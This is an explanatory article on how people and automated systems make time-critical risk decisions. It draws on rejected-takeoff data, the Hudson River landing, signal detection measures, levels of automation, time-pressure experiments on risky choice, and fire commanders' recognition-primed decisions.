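# Human judgement and automatic control in time-critical risk decisions

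## What is a time-critical risk decision, and when is it made well?

A time-critical decision loses its value unless it is made and carried out before a deadline set by events. When the decision concerns danger, the choice is usually between protective action, such as braking or evacuating, and carrying on. Drivers, pilots, police officers and emergency doctors face such choices, and engineers have built machines that take over part or all of the choice. Psychologists study how well people judge under these deadlines, and human-factors engineers study how to divide the work between people and machines.

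Some of these decisions take seconds. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway, the pilots must either stop or take off on the remaining power. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that the choice depends on a speed called V1. This is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still expect to stay on the runway, so they must decide before they reach it. Near V1, a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet every second. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and pull back the throttles.

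Other decisions take minutes. On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. According to the accident report by the US transport accident investigator (NTSB, 2025), the captain radioed about 20 seconds after the strike that the aircraft was turning back towards LaGuardia. Within a minute of the strike he had told the controller that it might end up in the river. All 155 people on board survived.

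The time budget of a decision is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. The response time is the time a person or a system takes to notice, decide and begin to act. Protective action can work only if the response time is no longer than the time budget. On the runway, the budget for stopping runs from the engine failure to V1, so it may be many seconds if the engine fails early, about one second if it fails just before V1, and zero if it fails after V1. The rules for certifying airliners assume at least one second for recognising the failure because, according to the FAA, a test pilot who expects a failure reacts faster than an airline pilot who does not.

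Flight 1549 shows that each option can have its own time limit. Investigators had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. When the pilots turned for an airport immediately after losing thrust, 8 of 15 attempts ended in a successful landing. In one further run, the pilot first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened and decide, and the landing failed. A single run is weak evidence, but it fits the captain's judgement that the runway was out of reach by the time he had stabilised the aircraft and analysed the situation, whereas the river remained an option until the aircraft ran out of height. Procedures also take time. Airbus had designed its checklist for double engine failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew, who lost their engines below 3,000 feet, never got beyond the first of its three parts.

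A person can also gain time by responding to an earlier sign of danger. Driving researchers call this skill hazard perception. It means anticipating situations that may lead to a collision, such as expecting a child to follow a ball that rolls into the road.

### Three tasks inside "judging risk"

Judging risk well involves three separate tasks. The person has to estimate how probable the harm is, decide whether that probability is high enough to justify acting, and act while action still helps. Someone can do any one of these well and fail at the others.

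Rejected takeoffs show at least two of these failures. The FAA guide reports 97 accidents and serious incidents between 1959 and 2003 in which an airliner overran the runway after its crew abandoned the takeoff. In 55% the crew began to stop only after V1, which is a failure to act in time. In about 52% the aircraft could have continued and landed safely, which suggests that the crew should not have stopped. Only about a fifth of the crews were reacting to an engine failure or engine warning. The rest stopped for reasons such as burst tyres, vibrations, noises and warning lights.

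These percentages describe how overruns happen, but they cannot show how often pilots choose wrongly. The 97 cases are the ones that went wrong out of an estimated 143,000 rejected takeoffs, and crews who continue with a warning light showing rarely appear in any public record. The guide also concedes that no analyst can see an event as the crew saw it.

Calibration measures the quality of probability estimates by how closely they match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, they happen about 30% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If 5% of all cases are dangerous, someone who answers "5%" to every case is perfectly calibrated.

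### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Finding out whether a person can pick out the dangerous cases requires signal detection theory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time because the nervous system is noisy. Psychologists in the 1950s extended the idea to yes-or-no decisions. Applied to danger, the theory holds that every case leaves an impression of how dangerous it is. Dangerous cases leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some safe cases look alarming and some dangerous ones look harmless. The person acts whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, which is the amount of evidence of danger they require before acting.

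Two kinds of error follow. A miss is a real danger that the person does not act on, or acts on too late. A false alarm is protective action taken when there is no danger. As long as the impressions overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, so the base rate (the share of cases that are dangerous) is 5%. Ann and Ben both look at all 1,000 and flag the ones they think call for action.

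| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged (of 50) | 80%: 40 hits, 10 misses | 90%: 45 hits, 5 misses |
| Safe cases flagged (of 950) | 10%: 95 false alarms | 20%: 190 false alarms |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 135, about 30% | 45 of 235, about 19% |
| All cases judged correctly | 89.5% | 80.5% |

Ben caught more dangers, but Ann gave more correct answers. Neither count shows who is better at recognising danger. Someone who never flagged anything would be correct 95% of the time and miss every danger.

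What one wants is a measure of sensitivity: how well a decision-maker tells dangerous cases from safe ones, whatever the willingness to act. The usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In words, it is the distance between the average impression that dangerous cases leave and the average impression that safe cases leave, in units of standard deviation, the ordinary measure of spread. One calculates it from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* by the formula in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*:

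d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For Ann, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12. For Ben, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is again about 2.12. They are equally good at telling danger from safety. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell the two apart at all.

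Ann and Ben differ only in their thresholds. The usual measure of a threshold is c, its distance from the neutral point midway between the two averages. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the formula c = −0.5 × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)], which yields +0.22 for Ann and −0.22 for Ben. A positive value means reluctance to flag and a negative value means readiness. Ben catches five more dangers than Ann but raises 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra danger caught. Whether his threshold is better than hers depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which d′ does not measure. A person who flagged 90% of the dangerous cases and only 10% of the safe ones would have a d′ of 2.56, which neither Ann nor Ben could reach by shifting their threshold.

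The base rate separately affects how often Ann's flags are right. Suppose that danger becomes ten times rarer, with 50 dangerous cases in 10,000, and that Ann works as before. She still gets 40 hits, but now she raises 995 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of her flags are right. Her colleagues may well conclude that her judgement has got worse, although only the base rate has changed.

Mixing up sensitivity and threshold leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. The inspectors can usually still see faults as well as before but have become less willing to reject an item, so a remedy for failing eyesight or attention would not address the cause. The same distinction applies to emergency doctors, who can err by undertriage (failing to transfer a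 severely injured patient to a trauma centre) or by overtriage (transferring a patient with minor injuries). In the simulation reported in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026), doctors spent an average of 2.6 minutes on a case and transferred 84% of the severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries.

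Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ depends on two assumptions. The impressions must follow a normal curve in both groups of cases, and the spread must be the same in both. If either assumption fails, d′ changes with the threshold. Equal spread is the more doubtful assumption, and yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm it. To check, researchers ask people for graded ratings and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

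When there is a deadline, a hit that comes too late to help is in practice a miss. Suppose that 10 of Ann's 40 hits came too late. Her hit rate drops to 60%, and a d′ calculated from outcomes drops to about 1.53, although she recognises danger as well as before. Anyone who measures outcomes on the job without recording response times will mistake slowness for poor judgement.

### Dividing the decision between people and machines

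A machine may help when people are too slow. In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the classic list of what people and machines each do better, for the planners of American air traffic control. According to the list, as Inagaki reproduces it, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines of the day were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

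Much of the human side of the list is out of date, because computers now store more than anyone can remember and recognise many kinds of pattern. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would one day build. The machine side has held up better, and its first entry, speed, matters most when the time budget is short. Critics have found deeper faults in the list, which is very general, contains no numbers, and permanently assigns each job to either a person or a machine. A person who does a job better than a machine when rested may do it worse when tired or hurried.

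A finer description came from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. They treated automation as a matter of degree. The level of automation is how much a system does itself, from offering information to acting without asking, and the scale in its later, simplified form has ten steps:

1. The computer gives no help.
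2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person.

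For urgent decisions, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the person does nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. A slow or distracted operator therefore causes a miss at level 5 and, if the machine is mistaken, a false alarm at level 6. The collision-avoidance system in airliners is at level 4 because it issues an instruction to climb or descend but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, who have five seconds to begin it.

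Each level also leaves the person with a different job. Someone who receives recommendations has to check them, and may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automatic system's output without checking it adequately. Someone in an automated car may have to take over at short notice, so it matters how long they need to resume control after the vehicle prompts them (the takeover time).

Most systems still need more than a single level to describe them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that designers can automate, each to its own degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki gives examples from the cockpit. Radar gathers information. A terrain-warning system analyses information by comparing the aircraft's position and flight path with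 a map of the ground. The collision-avoidance system chooses an action, and the pilots carry it out.

Automating one function well does not ensure that the next is performed well. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to pull up as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded. They had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft, and they forgot to retract them. The aircraft crashed. The alarm had worked and the pilots had chosen the right response, but they did not carry it out correctly. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically at full thrust could have prevented the accident.

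Even the way information is gathered can settle part of a decision in advance. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilots nominally decide whether to stop, but the designers have already decided that the bell will not be a reason to do so.

Choosing between human and machine therefore means making a separate choice for each function. A committee of the US National Research Council took this approach when it considered the future of air traffic control. It recommended a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most of the decisions. The right division can also change within a few seconds. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis of the rejected takeoff, the pilot should decide while the aircraft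 is far below V1, but the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.

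## How do people misjudge risk, and what does a deadline change?

Whether a machine should take over a decision depends partly on how badly people make it. Even without time pressure, people give small probabilities too much weight, overlook how rare a danger is, are more confident than their accuracy justifies, and cannot see how fast an object is approaching until it is fairly close. In experiments with a deadline, they look at less information and choose less consistently, but they do not reliably become bolder or more cautious.

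### Small and large probabilities

People who choose between gambles tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured the effect in 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. The sure sum that a student liked exactly as much as a gamble showed how heavily the stated probability weighed in the choice. Tversky and Kahneman described the weights by this function:

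*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability, *w*(*p*) is its weight in the choice, and γ (gamma) determines how far the two differ. If γ is 1, they are equal. The median student had a γ of 0.69 for losses. For a 5% chance of a loss, 0.05^0.69 is 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is 0.965. Their sum is 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives a weight of 0.11, or 11%. By the same calculation, a 95% chance of a loss has a weight of only 85%.

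The students' choices followed this pattern. When a loss had a probability of 10% or less, 80% of their choices were cautious, meaning they would pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk. When the probability was 50% or more, they preferred to gamble on losing nothing in 87% of their choices. People with these preferences overpay for protection against unlikely harm and take chances when harm is likely.

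This distortion changes the threshold for acting but not sensitivity. A 6% chance still carries more weight than a 5% chance, so a person who distorts every probability this way still ranks cases correctly from safest to most dangerous, but acts at the wrong point. Suppose a precaution costs 11% as much as the harm it prevents. It is worth taking once the harm is at least 11% likely, but someone with the median student's weights would, other things being equal, take it from 5% upwards. That person raises too many false alarms, and training in recognising danger would not help.

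The formula is unreliable for the rarest dangers. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. Most of the dangers drivers and pilots watch for are far less likely than 5% on any one occasion.

One explanation of the distortion is that the brain registers probabilities imprecisely. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, assume that it stores a probability as a noisy signal and then makes the best guess it can from that signal. If it registers values near 0 and 1 more finely than values in the middle, the guesses will on average be too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In a simple version of their model, with little noise and no prior reason to expect one probability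 more than another, the average error is roughly

2σ²*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

where σ is the amount of noise. This error is positive below one half, negative above it, and zero at 0, one half and 1. Tong and colleagues checked the idea against the answers of 86 people who had estimated what percentage of the dots in a display were of a particular colour. The estimates showed the same S-shaped error, although the task involved no gamble. The distortion is therefore unlikely to be just a matter of how people feel about losing money.

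### What practice leaves in place

In an experiment at New York University, Glaser, Maloney and colleagues (2012, *Comparison of Distortion of Probability information in Decision under Risk*) tested whether people weigh probabilities better when they learn them by experience than when they read them as numbers. According to Insurance Journal's *Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect in Making Decisions About Risk* (2012), participants played a kind of video game in which they fired bullets at rectangles on a screen. The bullets zigzagged and often missed, so a large rectangle was easier to hit than a small one. Over hundreds of shots, the players learned how likely they were to hit each size. They then chose between a large rectangle worth $1 and a small one worth $2. In a separate task, they chose between lotteries with the same prizes and chances of winning, but with the chances stated as numbers.

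In both tasks people overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. The two weighting curves differed significantly, so how people had learned the odds mattered, but after hundreds of shots their weights still did not match the true probabilities. Maloney remarked that the distortion would persist even in a world expert at the shooting task.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from this experiment, because the players had practised shooting but not choosing. The direction of the error also varies. According to *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, people in an earlier experiment who gambled on the accuracy of their own pointing movements gave small probabilities too little weight.

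A Japanese experiment gave people far more practice at the decision itself, which involved a deadline. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, asked 15 people to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal. The score rose towards 100 points as the press approached the limit, but a press after the limit earned nothing. The more a person's timing varies, the earlier they should aim. After every press, participants saw how early or late they had been and how many points they had earned.

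The 15 participants did this task 2,250 times over nine days. Their timing became steadier until the fourth day, and their scores rose. The moment they aimed for improved only at the very beginning, and on the last day 10 of the 15 were still aiming too close to the limit or too far from it. They aimed correctly on average when a late press was penalised no more than an equally early one, so their difficulty was in allowing for the deadline. Drivers and pilots who have to act before a fixed limit face a similar problem, and this result suggests that repetition will make their responses more regular without teaching them how much margin to leave.

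Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) list several experiments in which people planned their movements almost as well as possible, and others in which they did not, even when the experimenters showed them a summary of their last 50 attempts.

### Rare dangers and misplaced confidence

Base-rate neglect means judging how likely a danger is by how well the evidence fits it, without allowing for how rare the danger is. Someone who neglects the base rate would trust a flag from Ann, the invented observer, just as much after danger had become ten times rarer. They may even mistakenly conclude that because Ann flags 80% of dangers, 80% of her flags are right.

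The mistake affects action because a rarer danger requires stronger evidence. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 against danger before anyone looks at the case. At 0.5%, they are 199 to 1, so the evidence has to favour danger about ten times as strongly to reach the same final probability.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman of Dartmouth College analysed more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from over 40 NATO member and partner countries. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements given a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored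 better if they had made every estimate less certain.

The officials were overconfident by 33 percentage points on statements they thought very likely and by 22 points on statements they thought very unlikely, so they were especially prone to believe false statements. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about equally overconfident, so careers in security had apparently not helped. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

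These were quick answers to a survey, and professionals are not always overconfident. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But someone in an emergency also has to rely on a first impression. If they feel 90% sure and people like them are right 57% of the time, another look at the evidence is worth more than they think, if there is time for one.

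### How well can people see a collision coming?

Better calibration cannot help someone who has too little visual information. As an object of width *W* approaches at speed *V*, its image on the eye grows. At distance *D*, the image covers an angle of about *W*/*D*, which grows at a rate of about *WV*/*D*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *D*/*V*, the time to collision. In principle, then, an observer can judge the time left without knowing the object's size, distance or speed.

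The trouble is that the image hardly grows until the object is near. Suppose, as driving researchers often do, that a driver notices growth only above about 0.003 radians (a sixth of a degree) per second. The time left when the approach becomes visible is then

√(*W* / (0.003 × *V*))

with *W* in metres and *V* in metres per second. For a driver closing at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a stationary car 1.8 metres wide, growth becomes visible at 110 metres, with 5.5 seconds left. At twice the speed it becomes visible at 155 metres, but with only 3.9 seconds left. For a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide at the original speed, the driver has 3.7 seconds. Fast and narrow objects therefore give the least warning.

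The driver can see the vehicle long before this point, but not how quickly the gap is closing, so at 200 metres a stationary car looks much like one moving at the driver's own speed. This limit reduces the driver's sensitivity, and lowering the threshold for braking would only make them brake for every distant car. Other signs, such as brake lights or a queue at a junction, can reveal the danger sooner, and using them is part of hazard perception. The ratio of angle to growth is also accurate only if the closing speed is constant, so if the vehicle ahead is braking, the collision will come sooner than the ratio indicates.

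### Why haste costs accuracy

People who hurry make more mistakes even in simple tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is mostly moving. Psychologists explain this with the evidence-accumulation model, in which a person collects small, unreliable pieces of evidence and keeps a running total. The person decides that there is danger if the total reaches an upper boundary, and that there is none if it reaches a lower one. Boundaries that are far apart make decisions slow but accurate, because misleading pieces of evidence have time to cancel out. A person with a deadline moves the boundaries closer together.

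Suppose a person takes in one glimpse every tenth of a second and keeps a running total that starts at zero. In a dangerous case, each glimpse has a 60% chance of pointing to danger, which adds 1 to the total, and a 40% chance of pointing to safety, which subtracts 1. In a safe case, the chances are reversed. The person decides when the total reaches *k* or −*k*, and is right with probability 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^*k*). For *k* = 6, that is 92%.

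| Boundary (*k*) | Correct decisions with no deadline | Average time to decide | Dangers recognised within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 2.5 seconds | 19% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.8 seconds | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.4 seconds | 67% |

The boundary of 6 is clearly the best of the three when there is no deadline, but the worst when the deadline is one second. A person who insists on that much evidence is usually still undecided when the second is over, and a late decision counts as a miss. With a boundary of 2, the person recognises more than three times as many dangers in time, but also wrongly dismisses 30% of the dangers within the second, compared with 2% at a boundary of 6. Accepting more errors is therefore a sensible response to a short deadline, and lower accuracy under time pressure is not necessarily a sign of bad judgement.

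When the boundary is lowered from 6 to 2, the *d*′ calculated from the decisions falls from 2.8 to 1.0, even though each glimpse is exactly as informative as before. The usual measure of sensitivity therefore depends on how long people look as well as on how well they see.

The two boundaries can move separately. If the person keeps the boundary for "safe" at −6 and lowers only the boundary for "danger" to 3, they eventually recognise 94% of the dangers and take an average of 1.2 seconds over them, about half the original time. False alarms rise from 8% to 28%. Someone for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm can therefore recognise danger faster without missing more of it, as long as they can tolerate the extra false alarms.

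The model applies most naturally to questions that have a right answer. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, mention a 1999 study that fitted such a model to risky choices and concluded that time pressure had lowered the boundary. They object that the study did not consider whether pressure had also changed people's taste for risk.

### Does a deadline make people bolder or more cautious?

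Most laboratory research on deadlines is about that taste for risk. Experiments typically ask people to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with stated odds. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences* (Belli and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure reduced risk-taking in 61.5% of the effects and increased it in the other 38.5%. The direction therefore depends on the experiment, and because these percentages ignore the size of each effect, they do not establish that pressure makes people more cautious overall. For example, pressure shifts people more towards caution when the outcomes are losses than when they are gains, and when people read about the risk than when they learn it by experience.

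Experiments on time pressure show how much the details matter. *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher and colleagues, 2013) compared people who had four seconds to choose with people who had no limit. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015), each student had a personal limit, set at the time within which they had answered three-quarters of the practice questions. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in Sweden, the United States and Austria that gave some people at most 7 seconds and made others wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

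Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the shortest time limit, one second, and also tracked participants' eyes in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*. They studied framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. A participant might start with 60 yuan and face a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping it all and a 75% chance of losing it all. The sure alternative was sometimes "keep 15 yuan" and sometimes "lose 45 yuan". Both leave the participant with 15 yuan, so the wording should make no difference.

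| Experiment | People | Gambles chosen, gains | Gambles chosen, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues: 4 seconds or no limit | 176 and 95 | No effect | Fewer with the limit |
| Wegier and Spaniol: personal limit or low pressure | 40 | 40% with the limit, 34% without (not significant) | 32% with the limit, 38% without |
| Kirchler and colleagues: 7 seconds or a forced wait | About 1,700 | 61% with the limit, 67% after a wait | 53% with the limit, 46% after a wait |
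| Gong and colleagues, first experiment: 1 second or no limit | 26 | 11% with the limit, 36% without | 85% with the limit, 49% without |

When facing losses, people in a hurry became more cautious in two of these rows and bolder in two. Part of this contradiction comes from whom the hurried people were compared with. In their last experiment, Kirchler and colleagues added a third group, who could answer whenever they liked. Faced with losses, this group and the hurried group both gambled 45% of the time, while people who had to wait gambled 40% of the time. Waiting therefore made people more cautious, and hurrying had no measurable effect. The same comparison was inconclusive for gains.

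Random error accounts for some of the remaining differences. Olschewski and Rieskamp describe a choice between two gambles, *x* and *y*, by the formula

probability of choosing *y* = Φ((*U*(*y*) − *U*(*x*)) / θ)

where *U* is how much the person values each gamble, θ (theta) is how inconsistently they choose, and Φ converts the result into a probability by means of the normal curve. Suppose that *y* is the riskier gamble and that the person values it slightly less, by 0.25. If θ is 1, they choose it 40% of the time. If haste doubles θ to 2, they choose it 45% of the time. Their preferences have not changed, but an experimenter who only counted choices would report that time pressure had made them bolder.

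To separate the two possibilities, Olschewski and Rieskamp had each participant make the same choices twice, once with 2 seconds per choice and once with 30. In the first of their two experiments, 43 current and former students did this, choosing one gamble from each of 120 pairs. People picked the riskier gamble more often under time pressure. In the statistical model, their choices became less consistent, but their preference for risk did not change systematically. Slightly more of them also seemed to use a simple rule, such as comparing only the worst outcomes.

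Random error pushes choices towards an even split, so it could explain why Wegier and Spaniol's students gambled more often on gains, where the rate rose from 34% to 40%. It does not readily explain why they gambled less often on losses, where the rate moved away from 50%. It is an even weaker explanation for the results of Gong and colleagues, whose hurried students nearly always took a sure gain and nearly always refused a sure loss.

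Eye tracking showed that, with no time limit, the students looked at the two options about ten times and spent more time on the gamble than on the sure option. With one second to choose, they looked about five times and spent more time on the sure option, which was worded as either a gain or a loss. So they may simply have accepted anything that began with "keep" and rejected anything that began with "lose".

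The effect may not be so large. In a second experiment, with 24 students, one option appeared half a second before the other, and time pressure strengthened the framing effect only in combination with the order of the options, not overall. Some of the difference between hurried and unhurried students may also come from their instructions. The experimenters asked unhurried students to consider carefully and maximise their payoff, and showed them their points after every choice. They asked hurried students to respond as quickly as possible, and gave them feedback only when a response was late.

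Averages also don't show how badly some people cope. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2019) reports that people vary considerably in how well they decide under pressure, and that measures of cognitive ability help to predict this. In the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, participants under time pressure gave no answer in 2.5% to 6.2% of cases. The comparison of gambling rates excludes these cases, which in an emergency would be failures to act in time.

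### When the judgement has a right answer

Choices between gambles show what people prefer, but testing whether haste makes people worse at recognising danger requires cases with known outcomes. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014), in *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations*, used the records of real emergency patients. In a simulated emergency room, 97 nurses and student nurses saw 25 cases on a patient mannequin and a bedside monitor. They judged whether each patient was at risk of sudden deterioration from breathing rate, heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and level of consciousness. A patient counted as at risk if the real one had died, suffered a cardiac arrest or gone to intensive or high-dependency care. Participants had 20 seconds for each of 12 cases and unlimited time for the other 13.

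The deadline changed how the nurses judged cases but not how often they were right. When the vital signs matched what later happened to the patient, the nurses were right 90% of the time with the deadline and 88% without it. When the signs were misleading, they were right 39% of the time with the deadline and 41% without it. Neither difference was significant. Yang and colleagues estimated from the nurses' answers how much each sign had influenced them. Breathing rate had the most influence in both conditions, with a relative weight of 0.55 without the deadline and 0.59 with it. The weight of heart rate fell from 0.30 without the deadline to 0.10 with it. The nurses apparently saved time by paying less attention to heart rate.

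This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The timed cases came first and differed from the untimed ones, so differences in difficulty or growing familiarity could have hidden an effect. Yang and colleagues call 20 seconds a mild limit, long enough for the task. The nurses might also have missed more patients at risk but raised fewer false alarms, which could leave the share of correct answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues cite another study in which nurses' judgements got significantly worse under time pressure, and *Nurses' critical event risk assessments* reports that the influence of pressure depended on the kind of judgement.

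A deadline can improve performance. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) describes two experiments in which people learned by experience which of two outcomes tended to follow each of two cues. The experiments gave four comparisons between hurried and unhurried predictions. In one, hurried people predicted the more likely outcome more often and scored better. In two, their predictions changed but their scores did not, and in the fourth they scored worse.

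Less thought can bring a higher score because people often switch between predictions when they would do better to repeat one. If one outcome follows a cue 70% of the time, someone who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time, but someone who predicts it on 70% of occasions, to match its frequency, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If haste leads people to repeat the more common answer, their score goes up even if they haven't understood the base rate. The choices fitted a cruder habit of matching the prediction to the cue, which gives good answers in some situations and bad ones in others. In a search for rare dangers, always giving the more common answer would be disastrous, because it would mean never raising the alarm.

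### What can gambles show about emergencies?

Gambles with stated odds leave out the hardest part of most emergencies, which is working out how likely the harm is. A pilot who hears a bang during takeoff isn't given the probability of an engine failure and has to judge it from noises, vibrations and instruments. Researchers can therefore use these gambles to study how likely harm must be before people act (their threshold), but not how well people distinguish danger from safety (their sensitivity).

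When people learn the odds from experience, a deadline may not change how much risk they take. In their second experiment, Wegier and Spaniol let 49 students sample each option to learn what it paid before choosing. Time pressure cut the time they took from about 17 seconds to 10 but made no measurable difference to how often they gambled. The groups had only 24 and 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, laboratory results give the least reason to expect a shift towards boldness or caution when people learn from experience, which is mainly how drivers, nurses and pilots learn about risk.

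"Risk-taking" is also hard to define outside the laboratory. In the experiments, one option is sure and the other is a gamble. A crew with an engine warning near V1 has no sure option, because the aircraft may overrun the runway if they stop and may fail to fly properly if they continue. The finding that haste makes people prefer sure gains is therefore no basis for predicting whether the crew will stop or continue. For the same reason, the 61.5% of effects that point towards less risk-taking cannot be used to predict more false alarms or fewer misses.

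Laboratory deadlines also cause little fear. Participants stood to win or lose small sums, and in the experiments by Gong and colleagues they played only for points. Real danger adds stress, which may also affect decisions. Kirchler and colleagues cite an experiment in which acute stress made people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses. Results from calm students may therefore understate how the same deadline would affect a frightened person.

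The findings about how people gather information probably carry over better, because they recur in very different tasks. Students with one second to choose looked at the options half as often, and nurses with 20 seconds gave less weight to heart rate. Whether such shortcuts do harm depends on what people leave out. Yang and colleagues suggest that heart rate may be of limited value in predicting deterioration, and if so, the nurses were right to give it less weight. The students seem to have relied on the wording of the sure option and neglected the arithmetic, which made their choices contradict each other. People who have met a situation many times may know which signs they can safely ignore, which is one reason to study expert intuition separately from the choices of students new to a task.

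## When do experience, rehearsal and simple rules make fast judgement reliable?

People can usually trust a fast judgement if the situation offers consistent warning signs and they have had many chances to learn them. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. Very few people meet them in an emergency that happens once in a career, so organisations rehearse such emergencies, teach people about probabilities, or decide in advance what people should do.

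### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began to study how fire commanders choose what to do when seconds matter. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that commanders rarely compared options at all. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two.

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back through it to find every point where the officer could have acted differently. They counted 156 such decision points, and the officers had settled 78% of them in under a minute. At 127 of the 156, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it. At 18 the officer weighed options against each other, and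 at 11 the officer had to devise something new.

Klein and his colleagues summarised these accounts in the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander matches the situation to a type they know from experience. They then know what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what to do.
2. They imagine carrying out that action in this particular place.
3. If it works in their imagination, they do it. If it nearly works, they adjust it. If it fails, they drop it and imagine the next most usual action.

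One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. He thought first of the standard rescue harness. It fastens at the front, so his crew would have had to turn her over, and he could picture the danger to her and to them. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from behind, and he called for it. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options.

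A drawback of the method is that the first workable option may not be the best. The belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through it and fell, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists.

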